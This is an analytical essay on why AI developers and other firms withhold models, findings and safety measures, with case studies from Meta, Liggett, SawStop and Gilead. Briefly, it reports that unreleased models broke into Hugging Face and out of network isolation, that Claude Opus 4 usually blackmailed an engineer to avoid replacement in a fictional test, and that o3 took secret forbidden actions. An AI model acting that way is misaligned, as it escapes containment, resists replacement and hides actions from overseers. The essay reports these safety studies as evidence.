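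Graham also said that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic did want to offer models of this class widely later, and planned to test new safeguards on its weaker Opus models first. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that, nine weeks after the April announcement, Anthropic said it would make Fable 5, a version of its Mythos-class models, available. That timing is consistent with waiting for either safeguards or chips. Internal estimates from April of the computing needed for a wide release could show how much the chip shortage mattered.

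### GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities

OpenAI restricted some of a model's abilities instead of the whole model. In August 2026 it slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber abilities, the highest level in its safety framework. Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment" (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). On 1 September OpenAI said Astra had reached the critical level. It planned to release the model broadly soon, but to give only trusted testers its strongest cyber abilities at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

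The danger was credible because unreleased OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face during a test in July, as Інше ТВ's *Біда. Розробники ШІ вже не знають, як його контролювати* (2026) describes. Slowing the release probably put OpenAI at some disadvantage, because Anthropic said that same month that its own most capable models didn't need a pause as long as it followed its safeguards.

The later restriction cost less in lost sales, because most customers don't need a model that can break into well-defended computers. It also gave the developer commercial influence, because a security company with access to the best model has an advantage over one without it, and the developer chooses who gets access. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and restricting only the cyber abilities helped them convince governments that their models were acceptably safe and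 investors that they could keep growing.

Records of the applications that OpenAI refused would be better evidence of its motive than its announcements are. A company concerned only with safety would refuse only applicants who might misuse the model or let it leak. If OpenAI also refused trustworthy security firms because they competed with its own products or with its favoured customers, that would point to a commercial motive.

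### The model behind 722 mathematics manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by a model it had not released, along with a post called *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so other mathematicians could check much of the work without using the model or trusting the company. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

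OpenAI's reason for not releasing this model isn't clear. In November it said that it delays models that need more time to meet its safety criteria, and insiders told Mills that some unreleased models were hard to control, but neither statement was specifically about this model. The model might also be too expensive to serve to millions of people, or more valuable to OpenAI as a research tool. More than one of these reasons could apply.

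Publishing the proofs gave OpenAI most of what a firm normally gains from a research paper. The proofs showed researchers and investors what the company could do, but gave rivals little help in building a similar model. Finished proofs also leave out most of the failed attempts, so they are less useful for distillation than unlimited access to the model would be. Anthropic did much the same when the mathematician Levent Alpöge used a research version of Claude for his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Exame, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library said they had formally verified the proof.

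Hundreds of mathematical results came sooner than they otherwise would have. But mathematicians outside OpenAI still can't give the model their own problems, so OpenAI's choices determine which areas of mathematics benefit.

### Whom secrecy slows down

A developer that keeps its methods secret mostly slows others, but if every developer does this, even the leader can slow down. Suppose four developers each discover one useful method a month. If they all publish, each gets four methods a month. If one stops publishing, it still gets four while the others get three, so each developer has a reason to stop. If all four stop, each gets only its own method.

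A good enough in-house model can make up for this loss. A leader whose model doubled its research output would find two methods a month, still half of what it got when everyone published. Followers without such a model would stay at one method a month. In this example, general secrecy therefore slows the followers, and it speeds up the leader only if the in-house model makes it more than four times as productive.

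The example probably exaggerates the loss. Rivals rediscover methods, and researchers carry them from one company to another, as the many moves out of DeepMind suggest. Some secrecy may also encourage research, since firms have less reason to fund work that others can copy immediately. AI systems kept improving quickly while disclosure declined, though they might have improved faster with more openness.

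People outside the large companies have fewer ways to make up for the lost information. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reported a warning from the head of Iris.ai, a European start-up, that the restrictions would stifle innovation. Iris.ai has an interest in saying this because it benefits from free research, but Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* also describes private research as slowing the exchange of ideas that once drove the field. University researchers usually can't afford to rediscover a method by running many large experiments, and few can take a job at a frontier developer just to learn how it trains its models.

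Secrecy also slows safety research, because outsiders may be studying public models that behave differently from the strongest internal ones. It makes mutual restraint harder too, since no developer knows how far the others have got. Outside evaluators can provide some of the missing information, but РБК-Украина's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, citing Reuters, reported that in October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking to limit what evaluators could publish without approval, because they feared losing trade secrets. The companies were considering having employees supervise the evaluators and forbidding evaluators from working for several competing developers at the same time. The second rule would protect each company's methods but prevent the same expert from comparing two companies' unreleased models.

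## Avoiding or suppressing findings that would hurt the firm

A firm has reason to keep a training method secret because rivals could use it. It may also want to hide findings that are useless to rivals but would worry customers, give regulators a reason to act or help somebody sue. It can suppress such a finding or avoid making it by never running the study. Avoidance is much harder to prove than suppression because it leaves no finding to leak.

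### Why silence isn't always read as bad news

Economic theory gives a reason to expect firms to disclose even bad news. Suppose five firms sell products worth 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 to buyers, and each firm knows its product's value and can prove it for free. If they all stay silent, buyers pay the average, 30, so the firm with the best product proves its value. The remaining products are worth 25 on average, so the firm with the 40 product proves its value too. This continues until only the firm with the 10 product is silent, because it gains nothing by disclosing. Buyers can therefore infer that a silent firm has the worst product. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) each set out this argument, which economists call unravelling.

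Unravelling fails when buyers can't tell whether a firm has tested its product for hazards. Suppose buyers would pay 100 for a safe product and 50 for a hazardous one, one product in five is hazardous, and half of all firms have tested theirs. Firms that found no hazard say so. The silent firms are the 50% that never tested and the 10% that tested and found a hazard. A third of their products are hazardous, so buyers pay about 83. A firm that knows its product is hazardous therefore gets about 83 if it stays silent and 50 if it discloses the hazard.

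Market pressure to disclose risks also fails when buyers wouldn't suffer the harm themselves. A business choosing an AI model cares whether the model will make mistakes in its accounts, but it would suffer almost none of the harm if the model helped a stranger attack a power station. So it has little reason to pay less when the developer is silent about that danger.

### When it pays not to look

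Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* that compulsory disclosure can discourage testing. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested and is hiding the result, so the seller has to test to remove the suspicion. Once the law punishes hiding results, buyers can believe a seller who claims not to have tested. For example, if an untested product would then sell for 90, and a tested one would have a four-in-five chance of selling for 100 and a one-in-five chance of selling for 50, the average price is 90 either way. The seller would pay for the test and gain nothing on average.

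Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, likewise found that firms learn more about risks when they may withhold bad news than when they must disclose it, and that society can be better off as a result. The difference disappears under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm its product causes, even if the firm was not careless.

Less testing isn't always a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure leads to too much investigation, partly because some of it reveals what a thing is worth without making it better. He favoured compulsory disclosure for sellers. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, showed that compulsory disclosure is not ideal when owners know more than buyers even before investigating, as AI developers usually do.

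Liability gives a firm enough reason to test for hazards only if it is large enough to outweigh the expected cost. Suppose a test costs $2 million and has a one-in-five chance of finding a hazard, and fixing the hazard would cause a delay costing $50 million. Testing, including any fix, then costs $12 million on average (2 plus a fifth of 50). It also gives the firm a one-in-five chance of avoiding liability for the hazard, so the firm tests only if that liability exceeds $60 million. If the hazard would do $200 million of harm and the courts would make the firm pay a quarter of it, the firm doesn't test, even though testing would leave society $28 million better off on average.

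A duty to publish test results raises the liability needed to make a firm test. If the bad publicity would cost another $30 million in sales, the firm tests only when its liability exceeds $90 million. A duty to test works better. With $50 million of liability and no duty to publish, a fine of just over $2 million for skipping the test would be enough to make the firm run it.

The same trade-off affects how strictly regulators should enforce disclosure. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) finds that stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also reduces the search for information, so the best policy may tolerate some selective reporting. Letting a regulator watch the tests isn't always better. In a model by the economist Herresthal, a decision maker with a higher safety standard than the firm can gain from hidden testing if the two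 disagree enough, but loses if the disagreement is small.

Frontier developers say publicly that they test for some dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, so silence about the results should look suspicious. Outsiders know much less about whether developers study emotional dependence on chatbots or the loss of jobs. The theory therefore predicts that developers can most safely stay silent about findings on these topics.

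### Meta's research on its users

The best-documented recent precedent is Meta, because leaks and lawsuits have exposed its internal messages. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave company documents to the *Wall Street Journal* and Congress. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It added that for every problem on the slide except body image, 11 of the 12, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it made things worse.

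Court filings made public in November 2025, in a case brought by American school districts, describe a 2020 study called Project Mercury, which Meta ran with the survey firm Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project and internally blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company. One employee insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that keeping quiet would resemble tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes.

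Meta's spokesman said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. That may be true, since participants knew they had given up Facebook and may have reported what they expected to feel. But Meta could have published the result with that warning or run a better study. The finding was also plausible, because academic economists who paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018 found a small improvement in well-being too.

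Two former Meta researchers told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that, after Haugen's leak, company lawyers screened and sometimes blocked research on sensitive subjects. Internal messages showed staff being steered away from collecting evidence that children under 13 were using Meta's virtual-reality headsets. Meta called the allegations a false narrative built on selected documents, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual-reality division since 2022. It also pointed out that privacy law can require a company to delete data collected from young children without a parent's consent.

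In October 2025, a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that legal privilege didn't protect some messages in which Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about harm to teenagers. The judge concluded that the advice was meant to limit the company's liability. Meta described the exchanges as routine legal advice and denied that anyone had deleted findings.

These records also show why a firm might prefer not to do research that could produce damaging findings. Meta employed social scientists to study its users, and their work produced the findings that were leaked. A competitor that had never done such research would have had much less to explain in court.

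### OpenAI's research on jobs

Nobody has published comparable court records about an AI developer's research into harm, so the evidence comes mostly from departing staff. In December 2025, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing economic research with unwelcome conclusions, such as how many jobs AI might replace. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher who left OpenAI in September 2025, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other team member also left. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* both relay the *Wired* article, so all three count as one account.

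Gizmodo adds that OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, who is best known for political damage control. An economist who answers to the person responsible for the company's political standing may avoid a subject without being told to.

Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, had complained earlier. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that the company's prominence made it hard for him to publish on all the topics he cared about. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI disbanded his team and that the team's economists moved to Chatterji's group. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage also said he hoped to publish a paper on levels of AI soon. This was probably the work that OpenAI later held back while negotiating with Microsoft.

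OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should talk about hard subjects but was also expected to take responsibility for the outcomes, because it was putting AI into the world. Neither secondhand report of the *Wired* story identifies a finished study that OpenAI blocked. There is therefore little evidence for the first part of the four-part standard, that the work existed. The claim is more plausible as an account of which studies the team felt free to start.

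OpenAI's later publications are a partial test of whether it suppresses unfavourable findings. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) analysed 921 occupations covering 148 million American jobs. It put 18% of jobs, or about 27 million, at higher risk of automation in the near term, according to Forsal.pl's *Wdrażają intensywnie sztuczną inteligencję więc zwiększają zatrudnienie zamiast zwalniać*. A company that had banned the subject wouldn't publish that number. The accompanying article is reassuring in tone, though, and appeared under the heading "Global Affairs". In the autumn, OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) released data on how people in nearly 100 countries use ChatGPT for work, which other economists can analyse. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, emphasised larger budgets for projects involving AI.

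In June 2026, OpenAI invited outside economists to apply for a research exchange (OpenAI, 2026). It offered each project $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for an assistant, and access to data about how people use its products. The suggested questions included which occupations AI is displacing and who isn't benefiting. The first group includes Edward Miguel of Berkeley, who has long campaigned for more transparent research in economics.

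Researchers design and analyse the studies independently, but they get the data under a confidentiality agreement, share interim findings with OpenAI, and coordinate publication through a company review. The review is meant to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context", the last of which could cover almost any objection. The arrangement would be much more convincing if the review had a deadline and researchers had the right to publish over OpenAI's objections on context.

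Different findings would hurt different companies. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate large amounts of office work, so a gloomy forecast about jobs might embarrass OpenAI while supporting Anthropic's public position.

### Papers that make a product look bad

The *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was reluctant to publish results that made Gemini look bad, including safety comparisons with rivals such as GPT-4. One former researcher said the company had also blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might have looked like retaliation. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security weaknesses and said it gives the affected firm time to fix them first.

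Anyone with access to two public models can compare them, so blocking such a comparison usually only delays when the public learns the results. A study based on a company's private records of what users do is harder to replace.

The best-known dispute of this kind, also at Google, was over a paper that didn't involve private data. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics team, wrote it in 2020 with colleagues there and at the University of Washington. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued that ever larger language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudices from their training text and produce fluent language that people mistake for understanding. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions for doing so and said she would otherwise arrange to leave. Google announced that it had accepted her resignation, but she maintains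 that it fired her.

Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said that "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" ignored relevant work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that the team had submitted it for review one day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks. Timnit Gebru's colleagues replied that Google often approved papers at short notice, and that its reviewers normally checked for confidential information rather than missing references. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced an extra review for sensitive topics and had told some authors to take care to strike a positive tone.

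There is fairly good evidence that Google treated this paper differently because of its subject. The decision did not suppress the paper, which came out in March 2021 and became one of the most famous in the field. Any lasting loss would be the papers that other employees decided not to write, and nobody can count those.

### Late and missing safety reports

In 2023 and 2024 the leading developers promised governments that they would publish safety information about their most powerful models. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without such a report. Google told Nolan and Kahn on 2 April that it had tested the model and that more information was forthcoming, but a week later it had published nothing. It also didn't say whether the British or American government institutes had tested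 the model. OpenAI had released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing the tool's safety report. Later that April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a report, on the grounds that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report in August.

Outsiders knew that Google had tested Gemini, so by the unravelling argument they should have assumed the worst, but customers used it anyway. Google published a short report in mid-April and disclosed in a later one that the model had reached an internal alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, though not the critical level in its safety framework. A company determined to hide that result would probably have kept it hidden. Haste explains the delay better, since writing the report takes time and Google didn't hold the release for it. Still, people were using the model for weeks before they could read about its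 risks.

Since January 2026, the California law SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model, including a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks. Failing to publish the report is now a violation of the law, not just of a promise. Because the requirement begins with release, it doesn't cover a model that stays inside the company in the same way.

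### Contracts that keep people quiet

Leaks are a weaker check on companies when staff have signed agreements not to criticise them. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, helped expose the practice, which dated to at least 2019. Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms and that the company had never taken anyone's shares back. OpenAI then released former staff from the promise. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its past severance agreements had contained similar terms, and said it wouldn't enforce them.

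The absence of complaints from former OpenAI staff before mid-2024 is therefore poor evidence that they had nothing to complain about. Many companies use such terms, so their purpose may have been commercial and unrelated to safety, but they would still have discouraged warnings.

Under SB 53, developers also may not stop certain employees from telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to deal with critical safety incidents, and the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. It wouldn't cover an economist with an unwelcome forecast about jobs. From August 2026, European Union law was due to protect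 people who report breaches of its AI Act.

Outside testers have less protection. A company's terms of service can forbid probing that finds dangerous behaviour, and the company can suspend the account of anyone who tries it. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers promise not to punish or sue researchers who test models in good faith. Invited evaluators get better access, but they usually accept confidentiality terms in return. Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking to tighten those terms in October 2026.

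### What companies choose to study

Published papers can show which dangers companies investigate openly. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The study used an OpenAI model to help identify papers on safety and reliability, and found 1,178 among a reported 9,439. It then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses of AI, such as "clinician", "misinformation" and "addictive". It credited each institution for a paper according to its share of the authors.

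Only 4% of company papers dealt with these areas, compared with 6% of university papers. The company papers concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before release, while research on bias came mainly from universities. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have commercial reasons to avoid studying harm from products already in use, because the results could lead to lawsuits or regulation.

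The results for individual subjects only partly support this. The table gives the approximate number of papers on each subject per thousand generative AI papers, calculated from their figures.

| Subject | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| False statements and coding errors | 16 | 8 |

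The share of papers on false statements is twice as large at companies as at universities, which we wouldn't expect if companies simply avoided whatever might get them sued. Customers also complain about errors, so a company gains by fixing them. Overall, safety and reliability made up 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers. Companies fall furthest behind on medicine and misinformation, where university researchers may simply have more expertise.

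The data also have problems. The total of 9,439 equals the 8,261 papers labelled "all generative AI" plus the 1,178 safety papers, so it may count the safety papers twice. The search missed Meta's own website and deliberately left out system cards, the safety reports in which developers often describe risks such as persuasion. It also found no company papers on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published one in March 2025. In their four-week trial with almost 1,000 people, those who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it.

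A count of published papers can't show whether a company never investigated a problem or investigated it and didn't publish what it found. Strauss and colleagues want accredited researchers to have access to records of how deployed systems behave, with legal protection for the companies that provide them. Outsiders could then run the studies themselves, which would help in both cases.

### Whether developers hoard safety methods

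Most of the findings so far reflect badly on a product. Developers could also withhold favorable findings, such as a method for making models safer, so that customers or regulators see their models as the safest available.

Self-driving car companies seem to do something like this. They rarely share records of crashes and near misses, even though these could make everybody's cars safer. In *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Hauke Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed twelve employees who work with such records. The employees tended to see safety knowledge as a private advantage for their company instead of a public good. The records were also expensive to prepare, and sharing them caused friction even between teams at the same company. Twelve interviews can't establish how often competition is the deciding reason for withholding records, but the employees had little reason to invent a motive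 that makes their industry look bad.

If AI developers commonly withhold safety research for commercial reasons, they should mostly withhold methods that also make their products better. A self-driving car company has to convince regulators and passengers that its cars won't crash, so knowing how to prevent crashes helps it sell rides. Similarly, an AI developer would have a commercial reason to keep secret a method that stops its model from deleting customers' files. It would give up little by publishing a method that only makes human extinction slightly less likely, because customers would benefit nearly as much if a rival used the method and so would have almost no reason to choose one developer over another.

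Staff accounts fit this reasonably well. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote that its safety work focused on practical problems, such as abuse and self-harm, and that most of it was unpublished. This would be consistent with an OpenAI researcher's statement that the company publishes most of its research relevant to extinction-level risks. Two Anthropic researchers, asked about two years apart, said the company generally lets staff publish safety work, though teams weigh a paper's value against the effort of writing it.

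But companies also have innocent reasons to keep practical safety work private. A detailed account of how a company detects abuse would help people evade detection, and many internal results are too minor to be worth a paper. So the pattern doesn't show that companies withhold this work for commercial advantage.

Rivals sometimes learn about methods that a company hasn't published. In 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities. They didn't publish the full agreement, so outsiders can't tell how much it requires. Staff at different companies also talk to each other, which probably spreads methods around San Francisco much better than to developers in China or to universities.

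### Damaging results that developers published

Developers have published many findings that a company concerned only with protecting itself would have withheld. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4, in a fictional test, usually tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The following month it published a similar test of 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest blackmail rate, at 96%. Much of the press coverage treated this as a problem with Claude, so running the tests and publishing the results brought Anthropic bad publicity.

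OpenAI has published some findings that could hurt it. In September 2025 it released a comparison of AI and human work across 44 occupations in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did better than any OpenAI model. Former DeepMind staff said they couldn't publish that kind of result about Gemini. A month later, while already facing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In 2026 it published the estimate of jobs at risk and disclosed that an internal model had broken through its network isolation.

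These disclosures rule out a general policy of hiding bad news, but they don't show what fraction of it companies publish. A frightening result can also help a company by making its model look powerful, attracting safety researchers or supporting its case for regulation. The blackmail tests used invented situations, so publishing the results carried less legal risk than publishing evidence of harm to real customers. OpenAI's figures on suicidal users are the more impressive disclosure for that reason.

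OpenAI released those figures along with evidence that an updated model handled such conversations much better. In September, it had similarly reported that its o3 model took secret, forbidden actions in 13% of certain tests, and that new training had cut this to 0.4%. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said it was much harder to publish findings about a problem without also publishing a solution. Waiting for a solution makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit in the meantime, but the wait could be indefinite if the company can't fix the problem by retraining a model, such as when people lose their jobs.

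## Leaving out safety measures that cost sales or create liability

A company can know about a danger and how to reduce it, yet still sell the product without the fix, usually because the fix costs more than it brings in. It doesn't need to hide anything to do this.

A firm that cares only about profit adds a safety measure when its benefits to the firm exceed its costs. The benefits are the damages and fines the firm avoids, plus whatever extra buyers will pay for a safer product. The costs include the profit it loses when people use the product less. Suppose a measure costs $10 million to build, drives away customers worth $20 million in profit and prevents $100 million of expected harm. The firm needs more than $30 million in return, and whether it gets that depends on who would suffer the harm:

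| Who would suffer the harm | Extra that buyers would pay | Damages avoided | Firm's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who understand the danger | $80 million | $5 million | $55 million |
| Customers who underrate the danger | $10 million | $15 million | −$5 million |
| Strangers | $0 | $20 million | −$10 million |

The measure prevents the same harm in every row, but the firm adds it only in the top one. Economists call harm to strangers an externality, and it is the standard reason to expect markets to provide too little safety. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews the economic literature and concludes that liability matters much more for accidents that hurt third parties than for those that hurt customers, because customers can take their money elsewhere. One of his AI examples is a model that escapes during testing and commits serious cybercrimes.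 (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, and he favours compulsory insurance for the largest ones.)

Liability also deters too little when an accident could cause more harm than the company can pay for. Suppose a company worth $5 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose at most $5 billion, so its own expected loss is $50 million. It wouldn't spend $200 million to remove the danger. Trout reports strong evidence of this effect in environmental accidents.

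A company's owners may also be more careful because they would lose its future profits if it went bankrupt, but only if an accident is the most likely cause of bankruptcy. If the company is more likely to run out of money, spending on safety raises that risk, so the owners take even less care. Studies have found worse safety at airlines with thin profit margins, though other effects of being short of money could explain this.

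### A safer product as evidence against the old one

A firm with an older product has another reason to hold back a safer version, because releasing it gives people injured by the old one evidence that a better design was possible. Suppose 1,000 people have claims worth $1 million each, and each has a 5% chance of winning. If the launch raises that chance to 15%, the firm's expected damages rise from $50 million to $150 million, and the safer product has to earn an extra $100 million to offset the increase. A newcomer with no older product to be sued over doesn't face that cost. The replacement effect puts incumbents at a similar disadvantage, but it depends on future sales of the old product, whereas this motive depends largely on past sales.

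American law somewhat weakens the liability motive for leaving out safety measures. Federal courts generally don't let juries treat an improvement made after an injury as proof that the firm was negligent or the product defective. Lawyers can still use the improvement to show that it was feasible, if the firm disputes that. The rule generally doesn't cover improvements by competitors, so a manufacturer may have reason to hope that nobody else launches the safer product either.

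### Liggett's palladium cigarette

Liggett, an American cigarette maker, developed a cigarette in the 1970s that it hoped would cause less cancer. Its chemists treated the tobacco with a magnesium salt and the metal palladium. Tar from the treated tobacco caused far fewer tumours when they painted it on the skin of mice. Liggett patented the treatment in 1977 but never sold the cigarette.

Much of what the public knows about the project comes from James Mold, who helped run Liggett's research and testified for the family of Rose Cipollone, a smoker who died of lung cancer. He said that company lawyers sat in on the project's meetings and controlled its records, and that managers feared a safer cigarette would be treated as evidence against the ones they were already selling. According to an internal document, selling the safer cigarette in the United States would increase the risk of cancer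 lawsuits over existing products. Mold also said Liggett's president had told him that Philip Morris, a larger rival, had threatened to "clobber" Liggett if it went ahead.

Liability explains Liggett's decision better than the replacement effect does. By the end of the 1970s Liggett sold only about 3% of American cigarettes, so it had few sales to protect and many to win from rivals. But it had once been much larger and could still face claims from decades of customers.

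There were also respectable reasons to hesitate. A test on mouse skin doesn't show that smokers will get less cancer, and people might keep smoking if they wrongly believed a cigarette was safe. In 1988 the jury in *Cipollone* ordered Liggett to pay Rose Cipollone's husband $400,000 for breaking assurances in its advertising. The jury also found that Liggett had failed to warn smokers before 1966, but awarded nothing for this because it held her 80% responsible. It rejected the claim of a conspiracy to hide the dangers. An appeal court overturned the award and the family eventually gave up the case, leaving no verdict on why Liggett had shelved the cigarette.

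Later events fit the liability explanation. In 1997 Liggett publicly admitted that smoking causes cancer, so it had much less to lose by implying it. Four years later a sister company launched Omni, a cigarette that used palladium, but it sold badly. Researchers found that smokers who switched to Omni took in somewhat less of one tobacco carcinogen, but those who switched to nicotine patches reduced their exposure much more. The original cigarette might have disappointed in the same way.

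### Table saws that stop

Table saws mostly injure the people who use them, so buyers have a reason to pay for protection. In 1999 Steve Gass, a patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, built a saw that runs a weak electrical signal through its blade. Skin conducts electricity, so touching the blade changes the signal. A spring then pushes a block of aluminium into the teeth and stops the blade within about five milliseconds, so the user usually gets only a nick. The owner then has to replace the brake and often the blade.

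Gass offered the invention to the major manufacturers. In 2002 Ryobi nearly agreed to pay him 3% of the wholesale price of its saws, rising to 8% if most of the industry adopted the brake, but it never signed. Gass and his partners started their own company, SawStop, and began selling saws in 2004.

The manufacturers objected that the brake was unproven in mass production, that wet wood could set it off, and that it would add a lot to the price of the cheapest saws. SawStop later alleged in an antitrust suit that the manufacturers had also agreed among themselves to refuse it, because once one of them used it, the others would be easier to sue. They denied this, and the suit ended without a trial.

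Saw manufacturers faced legal risk whether or not they had agreed on anything. In 2010 a Boston jury awarded $1.5 million to Carlos Osorio, who had badly injured his hand on a $179 Ryobi saw. His lawyers used SawStop's brake to argue that a safer design had been available, and an appeal court upheld the award. Other juries did not always accept this argument, but manufacturers could no longer blame every such injury on the user.

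SawStop sold well to schools and professional workshops, which face the consequences when someone else gets hurt. Hobbyists choosing the cheapest saw were less interested, much like the customers in the middle row of the table.

SawStop also kept the safety measure off other companies' saws. When Bosch introduced its own blade-safety system in the US, SawStop sued for patent infringement and in 2017 won an order blocking imports. That year the US consumer safety regulator proposed requiring such protection on all table saws. It estimated that about 30,000 people a year needed emergency treatment for blade injuries. Opponents said the rule would give SawStop a monopoly, and SawStop offered in 2024 to give up a key patent if the rule took effect. The regulator withdrew the proposal in 2025.

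### Gilead's delayed HIV drug

In 2001, the American drug company Gilead began selling the HIV drug tenofovir disoproxil fumarate (TDF). TDF helped save millions of lives but damaged some patients' kidneys and bones. Gilead was already working on a related drug, TAF, which delivered the same active substance at a lower dose. It stopped work on TAF in 2004, saying the two drugs weren't different enough. It resumed work in 2010 and won approval in November 2015, about two years before its patent on TDF was due to expire.

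A *New York Times* investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, described internal documents that came out in lawsuits. A 2002 memo said TAF might have fewer side effects, and an employee had mapped out a schedule for putting it on sale in 2006. In 2003 executives worried that TAF would "ultimately cannibalize" sales of TDF. A memo that September timed the launch for 2015, as part of what the documents repeatedly called a "patent extension strategy". Analysts expected the plan to bring in, in the best case, more than $1 billion a year in profit from 2018 to 2020.

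Gilead (2023) called the article misleading. Its lawyers pointed to a 2004 memo that estimated $1 billion of extra revenue over six years if TAF came out in 2008. That estimate doesn't show that waiting was less profitable. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $3 billion earned in 2018–20 was worth about $720 million in 2004, while $1 billion spread evenly over 2008–13 was worth about $545 million. The comparison is rough, because the $3 billion is best-case profit and the $1 billion is revenue, and an early launch might have earned something after 2017 too.

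According to the California Supreme Court's *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2026), Gilead said the extra $1 billion depended on TAF being clearly better. The company argued that a 14-day trial with 30 patients hadn't shown this, so TAF would just have taken TDF's sales. This amounts to admitting that the replacement effect mattered. The remaining dispute is over how much Gilead knew about TAF's safety.

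The patients who sued said Gilead had been negligent in delaying a safer alternative to TDF. They didn't claim that TDF was defective, and they accepted that the data from 2004 were insufficient for approval of the alternative. The California Court of Appeal's *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2024) let the negligence claim go ahead, but the state's Supreme Court reversed that decision on 3 August 2026, by six votes to one according to Fierce Pharma's *Drugmakers don’t have ‘duty to innovate’, California court rules*. Two years earlier, Gilead had agreed to pay up to $40 million to settle about 2,600 federal claims.

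The California Supreme Court reasoned that a company can't reliably know a drug is safer before large trials, and noted that only about one in eight drugs that enter human trials is approved. It also feared that a legal duty would draw money away from diseases with no treatment and discourage companies from testing backup drugs. The court didn't decide why Gilead had waited.

Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers* notes that the court did not decide what happens when the safer drug has already passed large trials, or whether companies in other industries have such a duty. (The law firm represented industry groups that supported Gilead.) Patients can still bring claims under consumer protection or antitrust law.

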